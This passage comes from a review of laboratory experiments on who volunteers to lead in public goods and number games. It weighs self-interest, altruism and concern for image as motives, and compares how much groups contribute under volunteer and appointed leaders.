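Arbak and Villeval take the early figure as a sign that self-interest may have motivated some leaders at the start. But leaders who earned more than 20 tokens did not necessarily gain by leading, because players in leaderless groups also gave something. Judging by average gifts, leaders earned about 20.6 tokens in the first ten periods, while members of leaderless groups earned about 21.9. In the last ten periods, the figures were about 18.3 and 20.5. So most players probably lost by leading, even at the start, although some may not have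 realised this.

### Expected gain or altruism?

Arbak and Villeval consider three reasons for volunteering and look for different evidence of each in their experiment. Some players may lead for profit, expecting their followers to give enough to make it worthwhile. They should volunteer more when they expect a good response. Others may be altruists, who accept a loss because the group gains, and they should give about the same whether they lead or follow. A third group may want to look generous or important. Players concerned only with their image should give much less when someone else leads.

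Players' willingness to lead depended on what they expected from the others. When both of the other players were marked with a circle as below-average donors, players were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer, and those who did offered about 5 fewer tokens. Leaders were more likely to volunteer again if their followers had responded well in the previous period. With each successive period without a leader, players became about 3 percentage points less likely to volunteer.

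Arbak and Villeval read the response to low donors as a sign of self-interest, but an altruist could respond in the same way. A leader's gift does more for the group if it persuades others to give, so someone who cares only about the group's total also has less reason to lead a pair of likely free riders. These results show that volunteers think about how others will respond, but not whether they do so for the group's sake or their own.

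The donations are better evidence of altruism. Before the game, each player could give any part of a €6 show-up fee to one of three charities. In sessions that never used the circles, players who volunteered in more than 35% of periods had given an average of 91 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who volunteered in less than 15%. In the other sessions, the averages were 139 and 70 cents. Players in those sessions knew that the group might learn something about their donation, which could have encouraged larger donations. But frequent volunteers also gave more in the sessions where nobody would find out, so showing off cannot explain the whole difference.

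The link between charity and volunteering held mainly for women. Under the basic rules, a woman's chance of volunteering was roughly 7 percentage points higher for each extra euro she donated, while generous men were no more likely to volunteer than other men. Donations did not predict how much candidates offered.

### Do rejected candidates reveal a concern for image?

Evidence for the third motive comes from candidates who lost the draw. Players made 954 offers to lead, of which 242 were unsuccessful. After losing, candidates lowered their gift in 41% of cases, raised it in 22% and left it unchanged in the rest. Men cut their gifts by 27% on average, while women raised theirs by 15%.

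Women who volunteered but were not chosen cut their gift by 4.9 tokens if the successful candidate gave less than they had offered, and men in the same position cut theirs by 6.5. If the successful candidate gave more, the women added 2.7 tokens and the men cut theirs by 0.4. Arbak and Villeval conclude that some of the men had volunteered to look like leaders, and lost interest in giving when they could not have the role.

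This is possible, but the revisions are weak evidence for it. Players were anonymous and changed groups every period, and at the end of each period everyone saw what every member had given, so a follower's gift was about as public as a leader's. The main difference was that the others saw the leader's gift in time to respond to it. Two other motives could also lead a player to give less after losing the draw. A selfish player who leads in the hope of a good response would give less because a follower's gift cannot influence anyone else in that period. So might an altruist, who values a leader's token more because it brings in tokens from others.

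The cuts were also modest. Unsuccessful candidates gave 10.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.9 for followers who had not volunteered. Someone who gave only to appear as a leader should give almost nothing as a follower. Men hardly changed their gift when they saw a leader give more than they had offered. The Beijing experiment produced similar figures. Leaders drawn from the candidates gave 12.7 tokens, unsuccessful candidates 11.1, and players who had not volunteered 3.9, although only 22 offers were unsuccessful.

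The women in Lyon also did not behave like the altruists in Arbak and Villeval's account, who would give the same amount as leader or follower. They adjusted towards what the leader gave, as conditional cooperators do. For most volunteers of either sex, the revisions show a fairly general willingness to give, which weakens somewhat when someone else leads and gives little. Players may still care how they look to anonymous strangers, or to themselves, but this experiment cannot isolate that concern.

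### Paying to be recognised

Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010), in *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, tested concern for image more directly, by charging leaders to reveal who they were. They also wanted a game in which nobody would realise that the experiment was about leadership. Asking people "will you lead?" may suggest that leading is the right thing to do. In ordinary life, people often have to notice that they could lead before they decide whether to.

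Ninety-six students in Konstanz played in groups of eight. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired them at random within their group, and both players in a pair chose a number between 2 and 100. The player with the lower number received that many points, and the other received nothing. If they chose the same number, each got half of it. Two players who both choose 100 receive 50 points each, but either could get 99 by choosing 99. Players therefore undercut each other, and the numbers usually fall until everyone is earning very little.

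After each round, players saw all eight numbers chosen in their group. At some point one of them would choose a very high number, often 100. This almost guaranteed that the player earned nothing in that round, but many of the others then raised their own numbers, so earnings recovered for a while. Bruttel and Fischbacher counted a player as a leader if the player chose 100 in the first round, or later jumped by more than 30 to a number higher than any chosen in the previous round. By this definition, 39 of the 96 students led at least once.

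Players could pay 10 points, about half of what a typical player earned per round, to show their seat number next to their choice. Leaders paid in 16% of the rounds in which they led and about 3% of their other rounds. Players who never led paid in less than 1% of rounds. Some leaders evidently wanted people to know what they had done, but most leading choices remained anonymous, even though revealing one's seat cost little compared with what leaders gave up by leading.

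Even the payments have another possible explanation, since a visible seat number makes a high choice more noticeable and could persuade more people to follow. After a leading choice, 66% of the others raised their numbers if the leader had revealed the seat number and 48% if not, though the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract of the published version, *Taking the initiative. What characterizes leaders?* (Bruttel and Fischbacher, 2013), lists efficiency and generosity as important determinants of leadership and no longer mentions attention. Concern for image seems to motivate a minority of leaders, but it is probably secondary.

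The evidence that leaders cared about other people's earnings is stronger. Before the number game, Bruttel and Fischbacher had everyone make choices such as 2 points for each player, or 1 for themselves and 4 for the other player. The second option gives the chooser a point less, and less than the other player gets, but raises the total from 4 to 5. In three such choices, the first leaders in each group picked the larger total almost twice on average, while later leaders and non-leaders picked it less than once.

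These first leaders also earned the least, with 524 points over the whole game, compared with 576 for later leaders and 643 for players who never led. Gillet, Cartwright and van Vugt (2010) similarly found that, in two coordination games with groups of four, people with a more social outlook chose to lead, and leaders earned less than followers on average.

### Why do conditional cooperators go first?

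Conditional cooperators were the most likely players to volunteer in the clock experiment. Before the main game, Préget and colleagues had 40 students in Montpellier fill in the table of gifts described earlier, and used their answers to sort them into types. Fifteen were conditional cooperators and nine were free riders. Six gave more as others gave more, up to a point beyond which they gave less. The remaining ten fitted none of these patterns.

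Conditional cooperators led in 32% of their rounds, compared with 16% for free riders and 18% and 22% for the other two groups. All 15 conditional cooperators led at least once, while one player in each of the other three groups never did. In a statistical model that accounts for earlier behaviour and personal characteristics, a conditional cooperator was about 24 percentage points more likely to lead in a given round than a free rider.

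This is odd, because conditional cooperators seem to have the most to gain from waiting. A follower can match the leader's contribution, but a leader has to give without knowing how anyone will respond, and may end up giving generously to a group of free riders. Many conditional cooperators also give slightly less than the others do, which should make following even more attractive to them.

Leading may seem less risky to conditional cooperators than to free riders because people tend to expect others to behave as they do. In *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (2008), Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton asked players to choose a gift as leader, state how they would respond as follower, and predict how much their own follower would give. Players who reciprocated as followers tended to expect others to reciprocate, while selfish players tended to expect selfishness. Psychologists call this the false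 consensus effect.

Optimism explained only part of the difference, because reciprocators still gave more as leaders than selfish players with the same expectations. Since leaders were chosen at random, the experiment shows how optimism affects what leaders give, but not whether it makes people volunteer. Préget and colleagues could only infer that optimism also made their conditional cooperators volunteer.

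In the number game, Bruttel and Fischbacher paid players for accurate forecasts of what the others would choose. Leaders' forecasts were as accurate as anyone else's, though leaders slightly underestimated how high a number the others would choose after someone led. They also tended to underestimate the chance that somebody else would lead in the same round. They seem to have led because they thought nobody else would, and to have been realistic about how much good it would do.

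The two results may be compatible. Players in the number game had usually watched their group for several rounds before anyone led, whereas those in *Who Makes a Good Leader?* had to guess. False consensus may matter most before people have any experience of their group. This would also fit the fall in volunteering in Lyon, where many early volunteers may have found that their followers gave less than hoped.

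Préget and colleagues also suggest that conditional cooperators are simply more willing to give. When asked for a single gift before they knew what anyone else would do, conditional cooperators gave 13.4 tokens on average, compared with 4.7 for free riders. But in the paper's main model, which holds a player's type constant, players who had made larger gifts were slightly less likely to lead. Préget and colleagues regard this result as fragile, and it may arise only because type and generosity overlap closely. Leading may also appeal to conditional cooperators because the leader sets the standard, while a follower can match a low gift but cannot make the leader give more.

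Free riders who led gave about as much as conditional cooperators who led, even though they had stated in the classification task that they would give nothing whatever the others gave. That task was played once, while the main game lasted 20 rounds with the same people. Followers in this experiment raised their contributions enough in response for a leader to earn back an extra token, so a selfish player who understood this had reason to lead generously.

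Préget and colleagues doubt that most leaders were acting strategically, because players led about as often near the end of the game as earlier, even though there was little future cooperation left to gain. Leaders did give less over time, as strategic players would, but disappointed conditional cooperators would also have given less, so the decline is consistent with either explanation.

The sample is too small for much confidence in these comparisons. Free riders led in only about 29 rounds in total, and the estimated difference between their gifts and those of conditional cooperators is so imprecise that the true gap could plausibly be 6 tokens in either direction. The rates of leading are more informative, but each person's 20 choices are not independent. Some free riders may also have been willing to lead but gone undetected under the clock rule because they were slower than others,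 although Préget and colleagues report that speed was unrelated to type.

### Sex, personality and thinking ability

Researchers have found no consistent difference between men and women. In Lyon, men were about 10 percentage points more likely to volunteer under the basic rules, but offered no more than women did. When players could see one another's sex, the estimated gap in volunteering was only somewhat smaller and much less precise, although Arbak and Villeval report that it vanished. In Montpellier, men and women were about equally likely to lead, but women gave much less when they did.

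Men led more often in the number game as well. They made up 75% of the first leaders and 37% of players who never led. Bruttel and Fischbacher attribute this to differences in scores on a short cognitive reflection test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. Leaders scored higher than non-leaders, and men scored higher than women. Once Bruttel and Fischbacher accounted for these scores, being male no longer predicted leadership.

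Thinking ability probably matters more in that game than in one where the rules invite people to lead, because players have to work out for themselves that a bad choice in this round could help everyone later. Leaders also spent longer on their forecasts in the round they led and the one before, then chose their number more quickly than usual. They seem to have decided while forecasting what the others would do.

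Personality questionnaires have been less useful. In Lyon, players who were more open to new ideas were slightly more likely to volunteer, and more agreeable players slightly less likely. Bruttel and Fischbacher found no effect of personality in their 2010 analysis. In the published abstract, they describe leaders as more patient and more inclined to believe they control what happens to them, but no different from others in their attitude to risk. They measured attitude to risk through choices between lotteries, which may have little to do with trusting other people to follow.

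### Paying leaders changes who volunteers

Paying leaders is an obvious remedy if the cost of leading puts people off. Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2014) tested this in a laboratory experiment. With moderate compensation for the leader, average contributions were 63% higher than with an unpaid leader and more than 90% higher than with no leader. A larger payment did harm because it attracted leaders who were less morally motivated and made it harder to lead by example. *Leadership and Incentives* (2015), the published version, describes the people attracted by the larger payment as free riders.

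People who care only about money have little reason to take an unpaid leadership role unless they expect their followers to respond well. A small payment can help generous people afford to lead when they would otherwise hold back, but a large one makes the role attractive for the money alone. Followers may then see less reason to admire the person who takes it.

Power can make leading attractive in the same way. Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024), in *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders*, studied leaders who decide how much of the group's joint earnings to keep. They argue that both generous and selfish people will want this job. Even a selfish leader has a reason to contribute everything, since the leader can take it all back afterwards. A large first contribution therefore costs the leader nothing, so followers have to look at what the leader does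 with the proceeds.

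## Do groups contribute more under volunteers than under appointed leaders?

In two of three experiments that compare them directly, groups contributed more under volunteers than under appointed leaders. One would expect this, because volunteers in linear public goods games tend to give more than other players. In the third experiment, where some members benefited more than others from the shared account, letting people volunteer worked no better overall than appointing someone.

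### Volunteers and a copied sequence of leaders

Rivas and Sutter found the largest difference. They recorded which member led in each round under the clock rule, then imposed the same sequence of leaders on new groups. Each player had 25 tokens per round, and the marginal return was 0.4. The table shows players' average contributions in the first 16 rounds and in the last eight, when groups voted on whether to keep having leaders. The last column shows the average earnings implied by contributions in the first 16 rounds.

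| Type of group | Groups | Average gift, rounds 1–16 | Average gift, rounds 17–24 | Average earnings, rounds 1–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may volunteer | 17 | 15.70 | 10.95 | 34.4 |
| Sequence of leaders imposed | 14 | 8.74 | 4.12 | 30.2 |
| No leader | 14 | 10.04 | 4.96 | 31.0 |

Groups with volunteer leaders gave about 56% more than groups with no leader and 80% more than groups with imposed leaders. In a regression that accounts for the round and who was leading, followers of volunteers gave 4.9 tokens more than members of groups with no leader. The standard error is about 2.4 tokens, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10 tokens. Followers of imposed leaders gave 2.3 tokens less than members of groups with no leader, but the difference is not statistically significant.

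The regression implies that volunteers gave about 18 tokens and their followers 15, while imposed leaders gave about 12 and their followers 8. Rivas and Sutter conclude that volunteering raises everybody's contributions without changing the gap between leader and followers, which was 3 or 4 tokens in both cases. By these estimates, a volunteer earned about 32 tokens per round, slightly more than a member of a group with no leader, while an imposed leader earned about 27.

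Volunteers had no power over their followers, but their groups gave slightly more than groups in which a fixed leader could reward one member after each round (14.2 tokens). Groups gave much more, 20.8 tokens, when a fixed leader could exclude a member from the next round. Rivas and Sutter also tested groups in which one member gave last, after seeing what the others gave. These groups gave 10.9 tokens, about the same as groups with no leader, so giving in sequence does not by itself raise contributions.

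Volunteer groups contributed 63% of their endowment, 28 percentage points more than groups with imposed leaders. But the imposed leaders did unusually badly, since appointed leaders usually raise contributions. The volunteer groups gave only 11 points more than groups with one fixed appointed leader in an earlier experiment by Güth and colleagues. This smaller gap is probably the better guide to how much less a group would contribute if it appointed a leader, although it compares groups from two different experiments.

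### What happens when someone else inherits the sequence

Because the matched group's leaders follow a sequence copied from a volunteer group, what happens in the matched group doesn't affect who leads next. A volunteer may lead repeatedly because the others respond well, but the member with the same number in the matched group must lead just as often, however the others respond.

In one group in Préget and colleagues' Montpellier experiment, a single conditional cooperator led in 13 of the 20 rounds. Nine of the experiment's 40 players were free riders, so if an experimenter imposed this group's sequence of leaders on a new group drawn from the same people, a free rider would have more than a one in five chance of leading for most of the game.

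A reluctant leader may be worse than no leader. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's all-or-nothing model, conditional cooperators give only if they expect few enough free riders. In a group of four, a leader who gives everything raises by half the share of free riders that a follower will tolerate, because the follower knows that one of the others has given. If the leader gives nothing, that share falls, and with a marginal return of 0.4 no follower gives anything, however much they dislike earning more than others.

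Real followers are less extreme, but a leader who visibly gives nothing could still reduce the others' contributions more than a player who gives nothing unseen. Under the clock rule, someone who wants to give nothing can wait for another member to act or for the time to run out. An appointed leader has to reveal their choice before the others give. Part of the volunteers' advantage may therefore arise because the appointed leaders include people who wanted to give nothing and had to do so publicly.

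Rivas and Sutter also point out that volunteer groups with a leader in every round contributed the most. Eleven of the 17 groups had a leader in all of the first 16 rounds, five had no leader in one round, and one had no leader in three. This is weak evidence that leadership caused the difference, since a single round without a leader should not matter much. Instead, members of groups that were already cooperating badly may have been less willing to volunteer.

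### Votes on keeping volunteers

Before rounds 17 and 21, the volunteer groups voted on whether to allow volunteering for the next four rounds. All four members had to agree. Seven of the 17 groups approved it in the first vote and ten in the second.

These results understate support for volunteering, because one opponent could block it. If members voted independently, the results would imply that about 80% of players voted in favour the first time and 88% the second. Votes within a group were probably not independent, since members had similar experiences, but most players clearly wanted to keep the option. Groups with a leader who could exclude members were somewhat more likely to approve (57% in the first vote and 64% in the second), while groups whose leader gave last rarely did (11% and 17%).

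Rivas and Sutter did not let the matched groups vote, but imposed on them the other groups' decisions and any sequence of leaders that followed. The votes are therefore not evidence of whether people would choose to keep an imposed leader.

The gap between the two sets was almost as large in the last eight rounds (6.8 tokens) as in the first 16 (7.0). Yet in both sets, half of the four-round blocks had no leader because of the votes. The advantage may have persisted because the volunteer groups had learned to cooperate and kept doing so without a leader. Or the gap may have been very large with leaders and small without them. The averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

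Rivas and Sutter published the comparison in 2011 and again reported a significant advantage for volunteers. Préget and colleagues cite the published article as finding that contributions under volunteers were about 50% higher than with no leader and almost 80% higher than under imposed leaders, which matches the working paper. Accounts of the procedure differ, however. The working paper gives a limit of 60 seconds and a leader in 97% of the first 16 rounds, while a later description of the article gives 15 seconds and about 85%. A shorter limit would make volunteering more of a race, but the difference in average contributions does not depend on which account is right.

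### Asking one member to lead

In *To lead or not to lead*, Haigner and Wakolbinger also found that groups with voluntary leaders contributed more than groups with involuntary ones. They randomly selected one member of each group, who in some groups could choose to lead or give last and in others had to lead.

Préget and colleagues report that only 5 of the 18 selected members chose to lead. The evidence on volunteers therefore comes from five people and their groups, so one or two unusually cooperative groups could have a large effect on the average. The share willing to lead is also uncertain, because 5 in 18 is compatible with a true share from about 10% to just over 50%. That range includes the 49% who agreed to lead when asked in Beijing.

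The selection effect is especially easy to see in this design because the appointed leaders, unlike the volunteers, include people who would have declined to lead.

Groups might also contribute more under a volunteer than under an appointed leader, but less on average under a rule that relies on volunteers, because the selected member can decline. Suppose groups give 60% of their endowment under a volunteer, 50% under an appointed leader and 40% if the selected member declines. If 5 in 18 accept, groups that rely on volunteers give about 46% on average, less than the 50% they would give if the experimenter appointed the selected member. In this example, at least half of those asked would have to accept for the volunteer rule to do as well.

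Haigner and Wakolbinger also found that cooperation did not suffer when a selected member chose to give last. This fits the result in Jena, where Rivas and Sutter's groups gave about the same whether one member gave last or all gave at once. A refusal may also do less harm because it reveals only one person's reluctance; nobody asked the other three. When time runs out and nobody has volunteered, everyone knows that all four members have held back.

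### When members benefit unequally

Group members often gain different amounts from a public good, as countries would from limiting climate change. *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) studied this in Munich with 59 groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. For every token in the shared account, two members of each group received 0.4 tokens each and the other two received 0.8 each.

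In 12 groups, all members contributed at the same time. In another 12, the computer appointed one of the two low-benefit members to lead in each round, and in 11 it appointed one of the two high-benefit members. In the remaining 24 groups, any member could offer to lead, and the computer drew the leader from those who offered.

Average gifts were 7.2 tokens with no leader, 8.2 with an appointed low-benefit leader, 9.2 with an appointed high-benefit leader and 8.4 when members could volunteer. These differences are not statistically significant. Gifts were slightly lower under the volunteer rule than under the two kinds of appointment combined, which averaged about 8.7 tokens. Given how much the groups varied, the true difference could plausibly range from 2.4 tokens fewer under the volunteer rule to 1.9 more. The gap Rivas and Sutter found between volunteer and imposed leaders would be about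 5.6 tokens in a game with 20, which is outside this range, so an effect of that size seems unlikely here.

Volunteers compare more favorably with appointed leaders when the rounds in which nobody led are excluded. The table separates the three situations that were possible when members could volunteer.

| Who led | Share of rounds | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| High-benefit volunteer | 46% | 9.1 |
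| Low-benefit volunteer | 28% | 11.2 |
| Nobody | 26% | 4.6 |

Groups gave 9.7 tokens on average while a volunteer was leading, about a token more than under appointed leaders, but the rounds without a leader cancelled this advantage. Someone deciding whether to rely on volunteers should count those rounds, because a group may go without a leader when no one is appointed.

Groups led by high-benefit volunteers contributed almost exactly as much on average as groups with appointed high-benefit leaders. The volunteers' advantage came from low-benefit volunteers, whose groups gave 3 tokens more than groups with an appointed low-benefit leader. That difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not once Yu and Kocher control for the round and for the members' concern for others. They measured this concern with 24 choices between ways of dividing money with another person. Players who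 cared more about others were more likely to volunteer.

### Why low-benefit members stopped volunteering

Low-benefit volunteers contributed generously, and the rest of the group took advantage of it. The next table shows the approximate contribution for each role, calculated from Yu and Kocher's regression estimates, with the resulting earnings in brackets.

| Leader | Leader's gift (earnings) | Each low-benefit follower | Each high-benefit follower |
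|---|---|---|---|
| Low-benefit, appointed | 6.9 (26.2) | 5.4 (27.8) | 10.3 (36.0) |
| Low-benefit, volunteer | 14.2 (23.3) | 7.3 (30.2) | 11.2 (43.9) |
| High-benefit, appointed | 13.3 (36.1) | 6.0 (28.8) | 11.5 (37.9) |
| High-benefit, volunteer | 14.4 (34.8) | 5.2 (29.4) | 11.7 (37.5) |

A low-benefit volunteer gave about 7 tokens more than an appointed low-benefit leader, but the volunteer's three followers together gave only about 4 tokens more than the appointed leader's followers. The volunteer earned 23 tokens, while each high-benefit follower earned nearly 44. In groups with no leader, low-benefit members earned about 27 tokens because they gave little and benefited from the larger gifts of the high-benefit members.

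Low-benefit volunteers did badly as leaders because their followers added too little in response. With a return of 0.4, a low-benefit leader gains from contributing an extra token only if each follower adds more than half a token on average. Followers of low-benefit volunteers added about a third of a token, so the leader got back only about 0.8 tokens for each one contributed. A high-benefit leader needs just 0.08 tokens from each follower to break even. Followers of high-benefit volunteers added about 0.27 on average, which returned nearly 1.5 tokens to the leader. As in other repeated games, these estimates probably include some correlation that the leader's contribution did not cause, so low-benefit volunteers may have got back even less than 0.8 tokens for each extra one.

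Yu and Kocher attribute the weak response partly to disagreement about what is fair. Suppose a group contributes 40 tokens in total. If all four members give 10, the low-benefit members earn 26 each and the high-benefit members earn 42. For everyone to earn the same amount, 34, the high-benefit members would have to give 18 each and the low-benefit members 2. Equal contributions and equal earnings are both reasonable standards, but the first favors the high-benefit members and the second favors the low-benefit members.

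Followers behaved as if they were choosing whichever standard suited them. When a high-benefit member led, low-benefit followers added only about 0.15 tokens for each extra token from the leader, while the high-benefit follower added over half a token. When a low-benefit member led, high-benefit followers responded at about the same rate as the low-benefit follower, although they got twice as much from the shared account. The experiment does not show followers' motives, however, and some may have been protecting their own earnings.

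In the first round, half of the high-benefit members and a third of the low-benefit members offered to lead, compared with averages of 39% and 23% over the whole game. Low-benefit members became less willing to lead as the game went on, while high-benefit volunteers continued to lead about as often. Rounds without a leader therefore became more common. In the first five rounds, groups that could volunteer gave 9.7 tokens on average, compared with about 9.5 in groups with appointed leaders. In the last five, they gave 7.0, compared with about 7.9. These differences are small, but they changed as one would expect if the most generous volunteers were dropping out.

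High-benefit members could have led instead, and by these estimates they would have earned back the full amount of a generous contribution. But high-benefit followers earned more than high-benefit leaders, so each of them had some reason to wait for someone else to lead. They may also have underestimated how much others would give in response.

Appointing a high-benefit leader also carried a risk, because average contributions varied far more between groups with such a leader than between groups with no leader. Much depended on the first leader. In the six groups that contributed most over the game, the first leader gave 17.8 tokens on average, compared with 7.8 in the other five. First leaders who expected more from their followers gave more themselves, so their optimism may have influenced contributions throughout the game. With only 11 groups, though, this is tentative. It also doesn't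 show that volunteering solves the problem, since groups led by high-benefit volunteers contributed no more on average than groups led by appointed high-benefit leaders.

### Where the experiments agree

The experiments' results differ less than the headline findings suggest, because none shows a clear benefit from appointed leaders. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list Haigner and Wakolbinger's experiment among those that failed to confirm that an appointed leader raises contributions. The other two also failed to confirm this in comparisons of each type of appointed leader with no leader. Volunteers may have looked good in Jena and in Haigner and Wakolbinger's experiment partly because the appointed leaders did so little to raise contributions.

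In all three experiments, contributions were at least about as high while a volunteer was leading as under appointed leaders. Volunteers could produce this pattern by giving more themselves, even if people don't follow them more readily. Arbak and Villeval found volunteers no more influential than randomly chosen leaders.

The main disagreement is over how much groups gain from allowing volunteers. Rivas and Sutter's groups almost always had a leader, while Yu and Kocher's had none in a quarter of rounds. Unequal benefits may explain some of this difference, but Yu and Kocher did not test groups with equal benefits, and they also drew the leader from the candidates instead of using a clock. Xu and colleagues compared three selection rules and showed that the rule itself affects how many people volunteer.

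| | Rivas and Sutter | *To lead or not to lead* | Yu and Kocher |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members volunteer | First to give before the clock runs out | One random member accepts or declines | Random draw from the candidates |
| Who the appointed leaders are | Members given the volunteers' sequence | One random member | A random member of a set benefit type |
| Benefits from the shared account | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
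| How often a volunteer led | 97% of rounds | 5 of 18 selected members | 74% of rounds |
| Contributions with a volunteer, compared with an appointed leader | Much higher | Higher | Higher for low-benefit leaders, about equal for high-benefit ones |
| Contributions with an appointed leader, compared with no leader | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |

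## Are volunteers followed more closely, and why?

Groups may contribute more under volunteers because volunteers give more, or because followers respond more strongly to the same amount when it comes from someone who chose to lead. A group's average contribution does not show which of these happened.

The difference matters when deciding how to pick a leader. If volunteers merely give more, a group could do just as well by appointing a generous member. If followers respond to the leader's choice to volunteer, the same gift will have less effect when they know that someone told the leader to go first.

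### The comparison in Lyon

Arbak and Villeval compared volunteer and appointed leaders among 51 of their students. These students could volunteer to lead in the first ten and last ten periods, and the computer appointed a leader at random in the middle ten.

Across all sessions with the basic rules, candidates offered 12.0 tokens on average and appointed leaders offered 9.7. Much of the difference arose because 24% of appointed leaders gave nothing, compared with only 8% of candidates.

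Followers gave 5.5 tokens to the shared account when the leader had volunteered and 5.0 when the leader was appointed. This small difference may be due to timing, because contributions fell during the game and appointed leaders served only in periods 11 to 20. In two other sessions, where players could volunteer during those same periods, candidates offered 11.8 tokens and followers gave 4.8, slightly less than the followers of appointed leaders gave.

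Followers' gifts also tracked those of appointed leaders more closely, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for volunteers. This is weak evidence that appointed leaders had more influence, because a correlation also rises when leaders' gifts are more spread out. Appointed leaders' gifts probably were more spread out, since so many gave nothing. If the spread were 20% wider, a correlation of 0.44 would rise to about 0.51 even if followers responded the same way to each token a leader gave.

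Arbak and Villeval also compared followers statistically, holding the leader's gift constant. They estimate that followers gave roughly 0.8 tokens more to the shared account when the leader was appointed than when the leader volunteered, though the result is only weakly significant. They think a selection effect among the followers is a more likely explanation than appointed leaders having more influence.

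### Who is left to follow?

Generous people volunteer more often, so when a volunteer leads, the followers tend to be less generous than average. When the computer appoints a leader at random, some people who would have volunteered remain followers.

The table shows average gifts in Lyon and groups players by how often they volunteered when they could. The volunteers column includes the offers of unsuccessful candidates.

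| Share of periods in which the player volunteered | Gift as volunteer | Gift as appointed leader | Gift when following a volunteer | Gift when following an appointed leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 10.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 15–35% | 11.6 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Over 35% | 12.4 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| All players | 12.0 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

When they were followers, frequent volunteers gave more than twice as much as reluctant ones, whichever kind of leader they had. A group therefore loses a good follower when a frequent volunteer leads.

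This loss should reduce the average gift from a volunteer's followers by about half a token. About a quarter of players offered to lead in any period, so about a quarter of an appointed leader's followers would have been willing to lead, compared with only a sixth of a volunteer's followers. Unsuccessful candidates gave 10.2 tokens as followers, while players who had not volunteered gave about 4.4 if their group had a leader. (The average of 2.9 mentioned earlier includes non-volunteers in leaderless groups.)

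The volunteers' larger gifts work in the opposite direction. By Arbak and Villeval's estimates, each follower added about 0.3 tokens for every extra token from the leader, less than the break-even response of 0.5 in this game. Volunteers gave 2.3 tokens more than appointed leaders, which should have raised each follower's gift by about 0.7 tokens. Subtracting the half token lost through selection leaves an expected increase of about 0.2 tokens. Followers of volunteers gave 0.5 more over the whole game, but 0.3 less when the comparison is limited to periods 11 to 20. Neither figure suggests that volunteering itself had much effect on followers, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of a token.

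Arbak and Villeval contrast their result with the large advantage for volunteers that Rivas and Sutter found. They attribute the difference to Rivas and Sutter allowing several leaders at once, but Rivas and Sutter's working paper describes a single leader, the first member to contribute. A more likely reason is that Rivas and Sutter's groups in Jena stayed together for the whole game, while Arbak and Villeval's players in Lyon changed groups every period. A generous first contribution in Jena could therefore improve cooperation for many rounds.

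Some experiments avoid the selection effect among followers. In *To lead or not to lead*, only one randomly selected member could volunteer, so the other three were a random sample whether or not that member volunteered. But the five volunteers still differed from the appointed leaders.

A better design would ask every member whether they are willing to lead, then have the computer randomly either choose a leader from those willing or appoint someone by lot, and tell followers which it did. Researchers could compare followers who gave the same answer about leading under the two methods. Each follower would state in advance how they would respond to every possible gift, so that researchers could compare responses to the same amount. In some groups with appointed leaders, the computer could tell followers that the leader had offered to lead. This would show whether followers respond to the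 leader's willingness or to the leader getting the role by offering.

### Does volunteering reveal a cooperative person?

Followers may respond more to volunteers because they take volunteering as a sign of a cooperative character. In their 2012 working paper, Préget and colleagues pointed out that earlier experiments could not separate this kind of explanation from the generosity of volunteers, because nobody had measured the leaders' types. Their own experiment measured types but had no appointed leaders for comparison. It can still show how much a follower could learn from seeing someone volunteer.

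Bayes' rule gives the chance that a leader was a conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperators made up 37.5% of the players and led in 32% of their rounds, so the chance that a random player was a conditional cooperator and led in a given round was 0.375 × 0.32 = 0.12. Adding up the same product for all four types gives 0.238, the chance that a random player of any type led. Dividing 0.12 by 0.238 gives about 50%.

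| Type | Share of all players | Share of rounds led | Share among leaders | Share among other members | Average gift before knowing what others gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 37.5% | 32% | 50% | 33% | 13.4 |
| Free rider | 22.5% | 16% | 15% | 25% | 4.7 |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 15% | 18% | 11% | 16% | 9.0 |
| Other | 25% | 22% | 23% | 26% | 9.7 |

Seeing someone lead raises the chance that they are a conditional cooperator from 37.5% to about 50%, and lowers the chance that they are a free rider from 22.5% to about 15%. This is a modest update. From the last column, we would expect a random player to give 9.9 tokens and a leader 10.7.

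Meanwhile, the other members look slightly less cooperative because they did not lead, so their expected gift falls from 9.9 tokens to 9.6. Across the group, the two changes almost cancel out, because volunteering changes who leads but not who is in the group.

A conditional cooperator decides how much to give based on the average gift they expect from the other three members. Even if the leader's gift were hidden, learning that the leader had volunteered would raise that expected average by only about 0.1 tokens. But followers can see the gift, so they can learn little more about that round from the leader's type.

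Volunteering can be a stronger signal before anyone has experience of the group. In the first round, conditional cooperators led six of the ten groups and free riders led none. If leaders had been chosen by lot, the chance of drawing no free riders would have been about 6%. Repeated volunteering is also more informative. If rounds were independent, someone who led in two rounds would have about a 63% chance of being a conditional cooperator. The actual probability would differ because players who had just led were less likely to lead in the next round.

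Even if followers knew for certain that the leader was a conditional cooperator, their expectations would not rise enough to explain the Jena results. Their estimate of the leader's gift would rise by about 3.5 tokens, and their estimate of the average gift among the other three members by about 1.2. Followers of volunteers in Jena gave about 7 tokens more than followers of imposed leaders, which is equivalent to 5 or 6 tokens in this game. A small increase in optimism could lead to a larger difference over many rounds, as each round's gifts raised expectations for the next, but a generous gift from an appointed leader could start the same process.

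The leader's type may still matter because it affects how much the leader contributes. *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information on Own Social Value Orientation* reports that contributions are highest with a pro-social leader. This result does not show that followers recognise a pro-social leader or respond more strongly to the same contribution from one.

The evidence that cooperative types make better followers is mixed. Préget and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the types gave as followers, which depended mainly on how much the leader gave. This casts some doubt on whether it matters who is left to follow. But with only 40 players, the experiment could not rule out differences as large as those found in Lyon.

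### Do followers reward a chosen sacrifice?

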